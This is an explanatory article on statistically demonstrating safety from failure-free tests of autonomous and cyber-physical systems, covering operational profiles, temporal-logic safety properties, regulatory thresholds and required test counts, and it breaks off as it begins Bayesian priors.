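# Statistical verification of safety from zero observed failures in autonomous and cyber-physical systems

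## What it means for a test without failures to show safety

Statistical verification of safety means estimating, from a limited number of tests, how likely a system is to fail dangerously in use. Cars, aircraft, robots and plant controllers that are nearly ready for release seldom fail in testing, so the evidence is often a long series of tests with no failures. Whoever approves the system must then decide whether these results show that failures are rarer than an agreed limit, or only that the tests never included the conditions that cause them.

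In June 2013 the Canadian broadcaster CBC aired a dispute about a series of joints in an onshore gas pipeline. One side called their safety "absolute" because nobody had ever reported an incident or failure at the site. An opponent replied that the risk could never be zero, only "very small". In *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data*, Breitung and Maes (2015) try to work out how small that risk is.

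The claim of absolute safety rests on the most familiar estimate of a probability, the number of failures divided by the number of trials, n. With no failures, the estimate is zero whatever n is, so it is the same for ten sound joints as for ten thousand, although the larger record is far stronger evidence. A short clean record is also likely when the failure probability is small but not zero. For example, a joint with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking in each trial gets through 100 trials without a leak about 90% of the time.

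Breitung and Maes prefer a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior distribution describing how plausible each failure probability is before any data arrive. Their prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n trials without a failure, the average of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2), which is 1 in 12 after ten trials and 1 in 10,002 after ten thousand. Quigley and Revie (2011), in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, object that this prior is too pessimistic for rare events because it pulls the estimate towards one half, and they derive roughly 1/(2.5n) instead. The estimates differ because the methods make different assumptions before the trials begin, so further argument over the same failure-free record will not settle the difference. For a decision about safety, an upper limit is more useful than either estimate. Statisticians call it a confidence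 bound if the procedure that produces it errs no more often than a stated rate, such as 5%.

All of these calculations assume that future trials will resemble past ones. Four months after the broadcast, a different Canadian gas pipeline ruptured near Fort McMurray, Alberta. Every elbow in the line had passed a pressure test at 12,600 kilopascals, above the maximum operating pressure of 9,930, and the line had been in service since March 2009. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Pipeline Investigation Report P13H0107*, gas had been leaving the compressor station at 42 to 48 °C for 50 days, and the line had never run that hot for so long. The pipe expanded and squeezed one elbow until it broke. The elbow was also thinner than the engineers had assumed in their strength calculations. More pressure tests of the same kind would have increased n without subjecting any elbow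 to the load from hot, expanding pipe.

### Systems, disturbances and the failure probability

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns cyber-physical systems, such as cars, drones and reactor protection systems, in which software senses and controls physical equipment over time. A disturbance is anything in the environment that varies and can push the system towards failure, such as a gust, sensor noise or another driver's action. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) formulates the problem in a way that later authors have adopted.

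Their survey covers black-box testing, in which the tester chooses the inputs and observes the behaviour without using information about the system's internals. Sometimes that information is unavailable. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) deals with ship software whose suppliers may hide the code to protect their intellectual property. In other cases the tester can read the whole design but cannot analyse it. Analysts can prove things about a small neural network from its weights, but a network with millions or billions of weights is generally too large for that.

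The survey's model consists of a system, an environment and a safety property ψ, which states that some bad event will not happen, for instance that the test vehicle will not hit a pedestrian. Because the property concerns both the vehicle and its surroundings, a tester has to run them together. In each run, the system and environment respond to a sequence of disturbances x, producing a sequence of states f(x). The run is a failure if f(x) violates ψ.

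The environment does not supply all disturbances equally often, so the model attaches a probability density p(x) to each sequence. The failure probability is then an expectation:

P(fail) = E[1{f(x) violates ψ}] = ∫ 1{f(x) violates ψ} p(x) dx

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the run is a failure and 0 when it is not. The expectation averages these values over all disturbances, weighted by how likely each disturbance is. The system's design determines which disturbances end in failure, while p(x) depends on where and how people use the system. Knowing the design is therefore not enough to calculate P(fail).

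### An invented example: the delivery drone

Suppose a company has built a delivery drone that lands by itself in customers' gardens. The disturbances are gusts, sensor noise and obstacles. The company will accept the landing system only if it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 landings, a limit called the acceptance threshold, p0. So far the system has made 3,000 simulated landings without a failure.

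Real drones have crashed after encountering two of these disturbances. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025) describes two Amazon aircraft that shut off their own propellers in mid-air, one of them 217 feet up. Rain had caused their lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, to indicate that they were already on the ground. *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable* (Betz, 2026) reports that federal regulators opened an investigation in November 2026 after another Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit.

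Disturbances arrive in sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows very fast with their length. If a landing takes 20 seconds and the wind takes one of five strengths in each second, there are about 95 trillion possible wind patterns, not counting variations in sensor noise or obstacles such as a washing line. The 3,000 landings are a sample of these possible conditions, and their value as evidence depends on how the company drew the sample.

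*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's operational design domain from its operational profile. The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which the designers built the system. For the drone, these might be winds up to a certain speed, light rain and gardens above a certain size. The domain does not include how often each condition occurs. The operational profile is the probability distribution of the conditions that the system meets in real use, and is p(x) in the formula above.

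The difference can determine whether a system meets its safety requirement. Suppose the drone fails in 1 of every 50 landings in strong gusts and never fails otherwise. In a sheltered town where 1% of deliveries meet strong gusts, the failure probability is 0.01 × 0.02, or 1 in 5,000, well below the limit of 1 in 1,000. On a windy coast where 10% of deliveries meet them, it is 1 in 500, twice the limit. The drone and its operational design domain are the same in both places. A requirement of "fewer than 1 in 1,000" is therefore incomplete without an operational profile.

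### Two criteria, and proof as a third route

Corso and colleagues give two grounds for calling a system safe, which we will call the exploration criterion and the threshold criterion. The first is met when testers find no failure after "adequate exploration of the space of possible disturbances". The second is met when they find that the failure probability is below an acceptable threshold.

The exploration criterion depends almost entirely on what "adequate" means. Sitorus and colleagues restate the criterion with "finite exploration", which is too weak, since a single landing is a finite exploration. To define "adequate", testers need a measure of coverage, meaning how fully their tests represent the disturbance space. The criterion has the advantage of needing no probabilities, and Corso and colleagues recommend coverage measures when nobody has a probability model or failures are extremely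 rare. But Zhao and colleagues point out that even complete coverage by a chosen measure leaves the remaining risk unknown. Coverage shows which parts of the space the tests visited, but it cannot be converted into a crash rate.

The threshold criterion does yield a rate, but it requires the operational profile and a stated confidence level. For the drone, the usual formula requires 2,995 landings without a failure at 95% confidence, so 3,000 is just enough, provided the simulator drew gusts, noise and obstacles independently and in the proportions of real use. If the company ran all 3,000 in calm air, the landings satisfy neither criterion.

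Formal verification, a third route, proves that f(x) satisfies ψ for every x, whereas testing checks only a finite sample. Such a proof is stronger than any test record, but the methods have trouble with large systems, and a proof applies to a mathematical model of the drone and its surroundings, so it covers a cable across the garden only if the model includes cables. Both kinds of evidence will be useful in many projects, and *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, teaches sampling and formal methods within one framework.

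Black-box testing can have any of three goals. Falsification searches for any disturbance that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis searches for the failing disturbance with the highest probability in use. Failure probability estimation quantifies how often failures of any kind will occur. Only estimation produces the figure that the threshold criterion requires. A falsification search that finds no failures can support the exploration criterion, to the extent that the search was thorough.

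### How the two criteria can disagree

A system can meet the threshold criterion even when a search easily finds failures in it. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cut into the truck's lane while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. In 2,000 runs with noise drawn at random from an assumed distribution, the truck never collided.

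The team then trained two search methods on 1,000 runs each. Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to look for noise that is likely to occur and ends in a collision. After training, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs. Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous noise found so far. It produced nine collisions in 300 runs.

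None of those figures is a failure probability, because the search methods chose the noise. Only the 2,000 random runs bear on that probability, and at 95% confidence they are compatible with any value up to about 1 in 670. The truck would therefore pass a threshold of 1 in 500, but it fails the exploration criterion because a search found collisions. Neither result applies directly to the road, because the noise distribution was an upper limit on what a sensor may do and nobody had measured it on the truck. Also, in four of the nine collisions, avoiding the other vehicle would have required harder braking than the truck is capable of.

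The opposite disagreement, in which tests cover the disturbance space evenly but miss a fault that will show up in daily use, is more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues compare tests spread evenly over types of scenario with tests drawn at random from real use, and show that either plan can be better at finding a fault. For example, the drone's possible landings could be sorted into 100 types, each given 30 of the 3,000 tests, with only one type ever leading to failure.

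| | The faulty type is common | The faulty type is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real landings | 40% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures within that type | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Failure probability over all landings | 1 in 250 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance that 3,000 evenly spread tests reveal the fault | 26% | 96% |
| Chance that 3,000 tests drawn from real use reveal it | over 99.99% | 3% |

With the common type, the drone fails four times as often as the company allows, yet the evenly spread tests would still find no failures about 75% of the time. The plan runs only 30 tests where the drone can fail, too few to reliably catch a 1 in 100 fault, and the other 2,970 where nothing can go wrong. With the rare type, the same plan will almost certainly find a failure, even though the drone's failure rate is a hundredth of what the company allows.

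The threshold criterion is the right one for judging how often the drone will hurt somebody. Zhao and colleagues cite an old IBM study by E. Adams, which found that more than 60% of the faults in some large software systems were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could repair many of these and barely change the failure probability. The argument for taking rare failures seriously anyway is that the operational profile is an estimate and can change after testing. The elbow in Alberta held for more than four years. Then customers downstream needed more gas, the compressors worked harder to deliver it, and a temperature the line had rarely reached became normal for 50 days.

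## Deciding what counts as a failure and how rare it must be

Both criteria depend on a rule that classifies every run as a success or a failure. If the delivery company counts only crashes as failures, a run in which the drone lowers its parcel into a pond is a success. The same 3,000 landings may contain dozens of failures if the company also counts missing the landing spot by a metre.

Reliability engineers usually apply the word "failure" to individual components. Sitorus and colleagues, following a standard textbook, define a failure as the event in which an item stops performing a required function. A fault is the item's resulting state, and an error is a gap between a measured or computed value and the true one. The false ground reading that rain caused in the Amazon drones' lidar was an error. The component view is too narrow for a cyber-physical system, because subsystems that each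 work correctly can still cause a crash together.

### Writing a safety property as a formula

The company could write its rule in plain English. Corso and colleagues explain that testers often prefer a formal language, which is less ambiguous and lets a computer check each run. A common choice for cyber-physical systems is signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about quantities that change over time. To the "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬) of ordinary logic it adds operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), which can carry a time interval. One of the survey's examples concerns two aircraft:

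□[0,∞] ¬(d_h < 500 ∧ d_v < 100)

Here d_h and d_v are the horizontal and vertical distances between the aircraft, in feet. The formula means that d_h must never be below 500 while d_v is below 100. Two aircraft 200 feet apart horizontally are safe if one is 1,000 feet above the other. A violation is a near mid-air collision, so a run can fail even if the aircraft never touch.

The formula also yields a number, the robustness, which measures how far a run was from violating the property. For the two aircraft it is

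ρ = min over t of max(d_h(t) − 500, d_v(t) − 100)

At each moment the larger of the two margins counts, because one adequate separation is enough. The robustness of the run is the smallest of these values, because one bad moment makes the run a failure. Suppose that at the worst moment the aircraft are 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically. The margins are −50 and 30, so the robustness is 30 and the run passes. If the vertical distance is only 60 feet, the margins are −50 and −40. The robustness is then −40, and another 40 feet of vertical separation would have prevented the failure.

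Robustness measures the margin by which a run passes or fails, so it distinguishes a pass by 30 feet from a pass by 3,000 feet, which a count of failures does not. But when a property combines different kinds of quantity, robustness can depend on the units. If the drone must land slowly and close to its target, for example, measuring distance in centimetres instead of metres multiplies the distance margin by 100 and can change the robustness of the same landing. Corso and colleagues suggest scaling each variable by its range, but the tester may not know the range in advance.

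Whoever writes the property must also decide whether to excuse failures that no system could have prevented. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, uses a formula to excuse some collisions with vehicles that cut in. It allows the automated vehicle 0.1 seconds to start braking and 0.3 seconds to reach full braking, at 6 metres per second squared. If the vehicle is closing at 60 km/h, it must avoid the collision only if at least 1.64 seconds remain before impact and the other vehicle was visible for 0.72 seconds before it cut in. The simulated truck would have needed harder braking than it was capable of to avoid its nine collisions, so some of them might qualify for a similar exemption. Excusing such collisions is reasonable when the purpose is to find faults in the driving software, but any estimate of overall risk should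 include them because they can still kill people.

### Resilience as recovery within a time limit

The aircraft property forbids an event. Resilience is a separate property: after a disturbance has pushed the system off course, the system must recover within a stated time. Let e be the drone's distance in metres from its planned approach path during a 20-second landing. The company could require that whenever the drone is more than 1 metre off the path, it gets back to within half a metre in the next 5 seconds:

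□[0,15] (e > 1 → ◇[0,5] (e < 0.5))

Without the 5-second limit, no test could show that the drone lacks resilience, because a drone that is still off course when the recording stops might have recovered a moment later. Corso and colleagues call a requirement that something good will eventually happen a liveness property. Refuting one takes a formal argument, whereas a single recorded run can refute a safety property. With the time limit, a single run can refute resilience too. If a gust pushes the drone off the path at second 8 and it has not returned by second 13, the run is a failure whatever happens later. The "always" in the formula covers only the first 15 seconds because a deviation at second 18 would leave too little of the landing to judge the recovery, unless the company kept recording.

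As written, the formula has a loophole. A drone that swings from side to side passes through the half-metre zone on every swing and so satisfies the requirement. To exclude this, the company can require the drone to return within 5 seconds and then stay there for 3:

□[0,12] (e > 1 → ◇[0,5] □[0,3] (e < 0.5))

The limits should come from the physical situation. A drone descending at half a metre per second loses 2.5 metres of height in 5 seconds, which may be too much if the garden has a 2-metre fence.

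The drone needs a ban on collisions as well as a resilience requirement, because it can meet either one and violate the other. It can recover from every gust but hit a washing line on the way back, or miss every obstacle but drift into the next garden. If the company's limit of 1 in 1,000 covers both properties, a landing that violates either one counts as a failure.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

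A failure rate also needs a denominator. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related control systems, counts failures per hour for functions that run continuously and failures per demand for functions that act only when called upon (Ladkin, 2015, *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*). Car makers often count miles, and transport planners count trips. Test engineers may count scenarios, such as landings in strong gusts.

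Suppose each delivery, ignoring the flight home, is a 12-minute, 5-mile flight with one landing. The company's limit then has several equivalent forms.

| Unit | Same limit in that unit | What would change the figure with no change to the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (a landing) | 1 in 1,000 | Windier gardens |
| Trip | 1 in 1,000 | Two deliveries per trip would make it 1 in 500 |
| Flight hour | 1 in 200 | Faster flights |
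| Mile | 1 in 5,000 | Routes twice as long would make it 1 in 10,000 |
| Scenario (a landing in strong gusts, if 10% of landings meet them and the drone fails only then) | 1 in 100 | A different share of gusty days |

For a hazard that arises once per landing, however long the flight, failures per landing is a better measure than failures per mile. A company that reported failures per mile could halve its rate by serving more distant customers, without making its landings any safer. Driving is harder to measure fairly because a mile of motorway has different hazards from a mile of city street.

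None of these units measures the total harm from the whole operation. A customer who orders one parcel faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of a failed landing, but at the same rate a fleet that makes 3,000 landings a day averages three failures a day, or about 1,100 a year. To expect only one failed landing in ten years, the company would need a threshold of about 1 in 11 million landings. Some engineers therefore start with how many failures are acceptable across the fleet. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) mentions a proposed criterion called "effectively no fleet incidents".

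### Where thresholds come from

The strictest familiar threshold comes from aviation, where regulators of large aircraft expect each catastrophic failure condition to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. They derived the figure from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth of these accidents caused by faults in aircraft systems. The regulators therefore allowed one such accident per ten million hours for all systems together, and divided that allowance among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

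The limit applies to events such as losing all flight controls, and the software has no failure rate of its own. According to Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the aviation software standard DO-178C warns engineers not to infer a failure rate from the level of rigour used in development. IEC 61508 does accept statistical evidence about software. Even there, Ladkin notes, the numerical requirements apply to a complete safety function, including its hardware. The standard divides them into four safety integrity levels:

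| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year. The per-demand column is for functions that the system needs no more than about once a year. A drone may land ten times a day, so the per-hour column applies to its landing system. At the company's limit of 1 failure in 1,000 landings, the system would fail every 100 days, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. That limit would meet level 3 in the per-demand column, but the hourly rate is some 40 times too high even for level 1.

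A reactor protection system, which shuts a reactor down when instruments detect danger, may be allowed to fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands (10⁻³ per demand). With one demand a year, it would fail once in 1,000 years on average. If an independent backup is equally reliable, both would fail on the same demand once in a million years on average. This failure probability is acceptable only because demands are rare and something else can still stop the reactor.

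When no industry figure fits, engineers can derive one from a general principle. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, names several, which Betschinske and colleagues list:

- *As low as reasonably practicable.* The company must keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. Under this principle, Amazon would have had to justify removing a backup landing sensor even if its drones already met a numerical limit.
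- *Minimum endogenous mortality.* A new technology must add little to the risk of death that people face anyway. The usual starting point is the age group with the lowest natural death rate, older children, at about 2 in 10,000 a year. One technology may add a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year.
- *At least as good as existing systems.* The benchmark is a comparable system already in use. For the drone it could be an earlier model or a courier's van.
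- *Positive risk balance.* The system must prevent more harm than it causes.

These principles can lead to very different thresholds for the same machine. A drone that replaces vans on busy roads might achieve a positive risk balance while exposing people in their gardens to a new risk.

### The automatic braking example

Betschinske and colleagues set out step by step a worked example from ISO 21448. An automatic emergency braking system stops a car when it detects an imminent collision. A false detection can make the car brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may then hit it. In the example, this risk is acceptable if unintended braking is no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. Betschinske and colleagues interpret this as a positive risk balance, since the system is meant to prevent rear-end collisions and should not cause more than it could prevent.

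If traffic statistics show that all vehicles in a country drive M kilometres a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is B = M/A. Because both figures are uncertain, the standard suggests using the highest plausible M and the lowest plausible A, which gives the strictest requirement. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 150,000 reported collisions, B is 4 million kilometres. A safety factor of 2 raises that to 8 million. The accepted rate of harm, A_H, is then 1 in 8 million kilometres, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per kilometre. The standard also allows a correction for collisions that followed justified braking.

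So far the calculation counts every unintended braking as a collision. That is too strict, because often no car is following closely, or the driver behind stops in time. But the benchmark is too lenient in one respect, because it assumes the system can prevent every rear-end collision. Betschinske and colleagues point out that such systems cannot do this.

To correct for harmless braking, engineers convert the accepted rate of harm into an accepted rate of hazardous behaviour, R_HB:

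R_HB = A_H / (P(exposed) × P(uncontrollable) × P(severe))

Suppose another car is close behind in 20% of unintended brakings, its driver fails to stop in time in 10% of those cases, and half of the resulting collisions are serious enough to appear in the statistics. The fraction of unintended brakings that lead to a recorded collision is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01. This raises the acceptable rate of unintended braking from once in 8 million kilometres to once in 80,000, and the test needed to demonstrate it is proportionally shorter.

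The hundredfold relaxation depends on three estimates. If another car is close behind 40% of the time and its driver fails to stop in 20% of cases, the true product of the three is 0.04, and the accepted rate permits four times the intended harm. Betschinske and colleagues note that the formula does not account for the uncertainty in each estimate. They also report a criticism by Putze and others that the probabilities may depend on the system itself. A car that brakes abruptly may have fewer drivers following closely, while a fully automated car influences most of the situations it gets into. If several kinds of behaviour can cause the same harm, their combined contribution must stay within a single limit.

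The drone company can also start from its threshold and calculate how many injuries it would allow. Suppose someone is within reach in 1 of every 50 failed landings, and the drone injures that person half the time. Then 1 failed landing in 100 causes an injury, and a fleet with 1,100 failed landings a year would injure about 11 people. The company accepts those injuries when it sets its threshold at 1 in 1,000.

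### What regulators of automated driving require

Of three sets of government rules for cars as of late 2026, only EU Regulation 2022/1426 contains such a figure. It makes the manufacturer responsible for defining acceptance criteria, using accident data, the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but the manufacturer may use another measure if it can demonstrate an absence of unreasonable risk. Guidance from the Commission's Joint Research Centre mentions injury rates, collision rates and impact energy as alternatives.

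The regulation also sets a comparative requirement, but gives no numerical threshold for it. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) quotes it as requiring the manufacturer to show that the system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. A vehicle that is safer than human drivers on main roads would still fail this requirement if it hit more cyclists than they do at junctions.

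Until March 2026, these rules let manufacturers register at most 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended them that month and began lifting the limit, first for automated valet parking, for which it added separate technical requirements. It kept the indicative 10⁻⁷. At that rate, 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would cause about one death every two years.

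The United Nations regulation on automated driving systems sets a qualitative standard, under which manufacturers must demonstrate that a system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), they must do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and the regulation prescribes no fixed test procedures. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general comparator. Manufacturers may compare their system with crash data for a population of drivers or with a model of good driving behaviour, and must explain their choice. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a parallel UN text for countries that use a different vehicle agreement, such as the United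 States, also avoids a single "bright-line performance metric".

National delegates voted for both texts in June 2026, but the regulation was not yet in force at the start of December. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them object. An official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected it to take effect in January 2027.

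Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets a qualitative standard. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. This second aim concerns total harm, which can rise even when vehicles meet a per-mile or per-hour limit if people travel more.

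With a published number, manufacturers know what they have to show, and outsiders can check whether they showed it and see what the standard leaves out. When the Commission consulted on its draft, the road-safety group ETSC asked it to count serious injuries as well as deaths and to tighten the standard over time.

The argument against a fixed number is that there is little good data for setting one. The Joint Research Centre acknowledges that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from aggregate accident data and does not reflect careful driving. Those data include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a limit based on careful drivers alone would probably be stricter. It is difficult to break the figures down to match one vehicle's operational design domain, because countries record severity differently and the worst crashes are few. A single figure for all vehicles could be too lenient for a slow shuttle and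 unsuitable for a motorway truck.

A manufacturer needs a numerical threshold to run a statistical test. If the standard is only qualitative, the company that wants approval chooses the threshold, and the authority has to judge that choice as well as the test results. The EU's footnote at least gives the authority a figure to compare with the manufacturer's own, and a reason to ask for an explanation if the manufacturer's is weaker.

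## Calculating how many failure-free tests are needed

A company that has a threshold and an operational profile can calculate the length of its test in advance. The figure of 2,995 landings is based on a hypothetical drone that is only just unacceptable because it fails in exactly 1 landing in 1,000. The test must be long enough that this drone is unlikely to pass by luck.

The drone completes one landing safely with probability 0.999. If the landings are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, it completes n of them with probability 0.999ⁿ. That is 37% for 1,000 landings and just under 5% for 2,995. In general, a system at the threshold p0 passes with probability (1 − p0)ⁿ. If the company will tolerate at most a chance α of passing such a system, it needs

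(1 − p0)ⁿ ≤ α, which means n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − p0)

The confidence level is 1 − α, so α = 0.05 corresponds to 95%. A drone with a failure rate above the threshold is less likely to pass than one at the threshold, so every unacceptable drone has at most probability α of passing.

When the threshold p0 is small, ln(1 − p0) is about −p0. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, 95% confidence requires about 3/p0 failure-free tests. Statisticians call this the rule of three and often use it in reverse. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

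For a system that runs continuously, the threshold is a rate λ per hour or mile. The chance of running for time t without a failure is e^(−λt), and the required time is −ln α / λ. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would need five and a half years to accumulate those hours.

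| Threshold | Tests at 95% | Tests at 99% | Time for the 95% test at 20 seconds a landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 299 | 459 | 1.7 hours |
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 17 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ | 29,956 | 46,050 | 7 days |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 460,515 | 69 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 1.9 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 19 years |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 461 million | 190 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 1,900 years |

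Making the threshold ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests, whereas raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more.

The formula applies only if nobody adjusts the system to fit the test. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) used it in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* to choose how many faces to show to software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-service tills. To support an error rate below 5% at 95% confidence, they needed 59 people under 18 and used 60. But they set the software's cut-off age after seeing its estimates, choosing one just high enough to catch everyone under 18 in the set, so the software was bound to pass. They acknowledge that choosing the cut-off afterwards can make the software look more reliable than it is, and they treat the formula as a rule of thumb. To claim the full 95% confidence, a tester would have to fix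 the cut-off first and then test it on new faces.

### A looser formula in the literature

For the same situation, Corso and colleagues give a formula that requires far more tests. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of many independent results is likely to be from its true mean. After N tests without a failure, they write

Pr[P(fail) ≥ p0] ≤ 2e^(−2N·p0²)

With p0 = 0.001, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 only when N reaches about 1.84 million, more than 600 times the 2,995 tests that the exact formula requires. For the drone's 3,000 landings, the right-hand side is 1.99, so the formula gives no useful limit, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

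Hoeffding's inequality is valid for rare failures, but it requires far more tests than the exact formula. It covers any results between 0 and 1, including widely varying ones, for which the error in an average shrinks only as 1/√N. The number of tests it requires therefore grows with 1/p0². Results that are nearly always 0 vary much less, and the exact formula accounts for this, so the number of tests it requires grows only with 1/p0. At a threshold of one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality requires 1.84 trillion tests, while the exact formula requires 3 million.

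A separate problem is that the left-hand side assigns a probability to P(fail), as if the drone's failure probability were random. Hoeffding's inequality belongs to frequentist statistics, in which the failure probability is a fixed, unknown number and only the test results are random. A correct version is that if P(fail) is at least p0, the chance of N tests without a failure is at most e^(−2N·p0²). An assessor needs a Bayesian prior to assign a probability to P(fail) itself.

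The survey also describes hypothesis testing, in which the tester keeps a starting assumption, the null hypothesis, unless the data contradict it. In the survey's example, the null hypothesis is that the failure probability is below the threshold. An authority should not approve systems this way, because a company that ran no tests would pass. The zero-failure test instead assumes that the system is unacceptable, and the company has to produce evidence against that assumption.

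### How often a good system fails the test

A system that is only moderately safer than required will often fail a zero-failure test. A drone that fails in 1 landing in 3,000 is three times safer than the company requires, but has only a 37% chance of completing 2,995 landings without a failure. Even a drone ten times safer than required has only a 74% chance of passing. A drone must be about 28 times safer than required to have a 90% chance.

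The company can reduce this problem by running a longer test and allowing a failure or two. When failures are rare, their number follows a Poisson distribution whose mean m is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure (the number of landings, hours or miles). The chance of no failures is e^(−m), and the chance of at most one is e^(−m)(1 + m). Setting each expression equal to 0.05 gives m = 3.00 and m = 4.74, and the same calculation for at most two failures gives m = 6.30. After zero, one or two failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3.00, 4.74 or 6.30 divided by the exposure.

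If one of the drone's 3,000 landings had failed, the upper bound would have been about 1 in 630 instead of 1 in 1,000. To reach the 1 in 1,000 bound, a test that allows one failure needs about 4,700 landings, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. The table shows how often drones of different quality would pass each test.

| True failure probability | No failures allowed, 2,995 landings | One allowed, about 4,700 | Two allowed, about 6,300 |
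|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 31% | 39% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 37% | 53% | 65% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

All three tests protect the public equally against a drone at the threshold, but the longer ones reject fewer good drones. For a drone that fails once in 10,000 landings, roughly doubling the length of the test cuts the chance of wrongly rejecting it from 26% to 3%. The company must choose the number of allowed failures before it starts. If it plans for none but extends the test when one occurs, a drone at the threshold gets a second chance, and its chance of passing rises above 5%.

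### What 95% confidence means

A 95% confidence level means that the test rejects an unacceptable system at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that a system that passes has a 95% probability of being acceptable. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues interpret it this second way when they define confidence as a lower bound on the probability that the reliability claim is correct.

The chance that an unacceptable system passes can be very different from the share of passing systems that are unacceptable. Suppose an authority tests 1,000 landing systems from many suppliers at 95% confidence. Of these, 900 narrowly miss the requirement, failing in 1 landing in 1,000, and the other 100 fail a tenth as often. About 45 of the unacceptable systems pass, along with about 74 of the good ones, so 38% of the systems that pass are unacceptable even though the authority ran every test correctly. If only 100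 of the 1,000 systems had been unacceptable, that share would have been under 1%. The authority cannot tell from a system's test result alone which of these situations it is in.

The upper bound is not an estimate of how often the system will fail. Voas, Voas and Miller, in *A Model for Assessing the Liability of Seemingly Correct Software*, propose that insurers set a premium by multiplying the bound by the loss from a failure. For software that has passed 1,000 tests and could cause a loss of $1 million, the premium for a single run is about $3,000 at 95% confidence and about $6,900 at 99.9%. The software and its test record are the same, so the premiums differ only because of the confidence level the insurer chose. To calculate the expected loss, an insurer would need an average failure probability, and when no test has failed, only a Bayesian calculation gives a useful one.

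### Bayesian answers and the choice of prior

A Bayesian assessor can legitimately say that a drone has a 95% probability of meeting the threshold, because the prior supplies what the test result lacks. The usual priors for a failure probability belong to a family called beta distributions, each described by two positive numbers, a and b. After n tests with r failures, the average of the updated distribution is

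(a + r) / (a + b + n)

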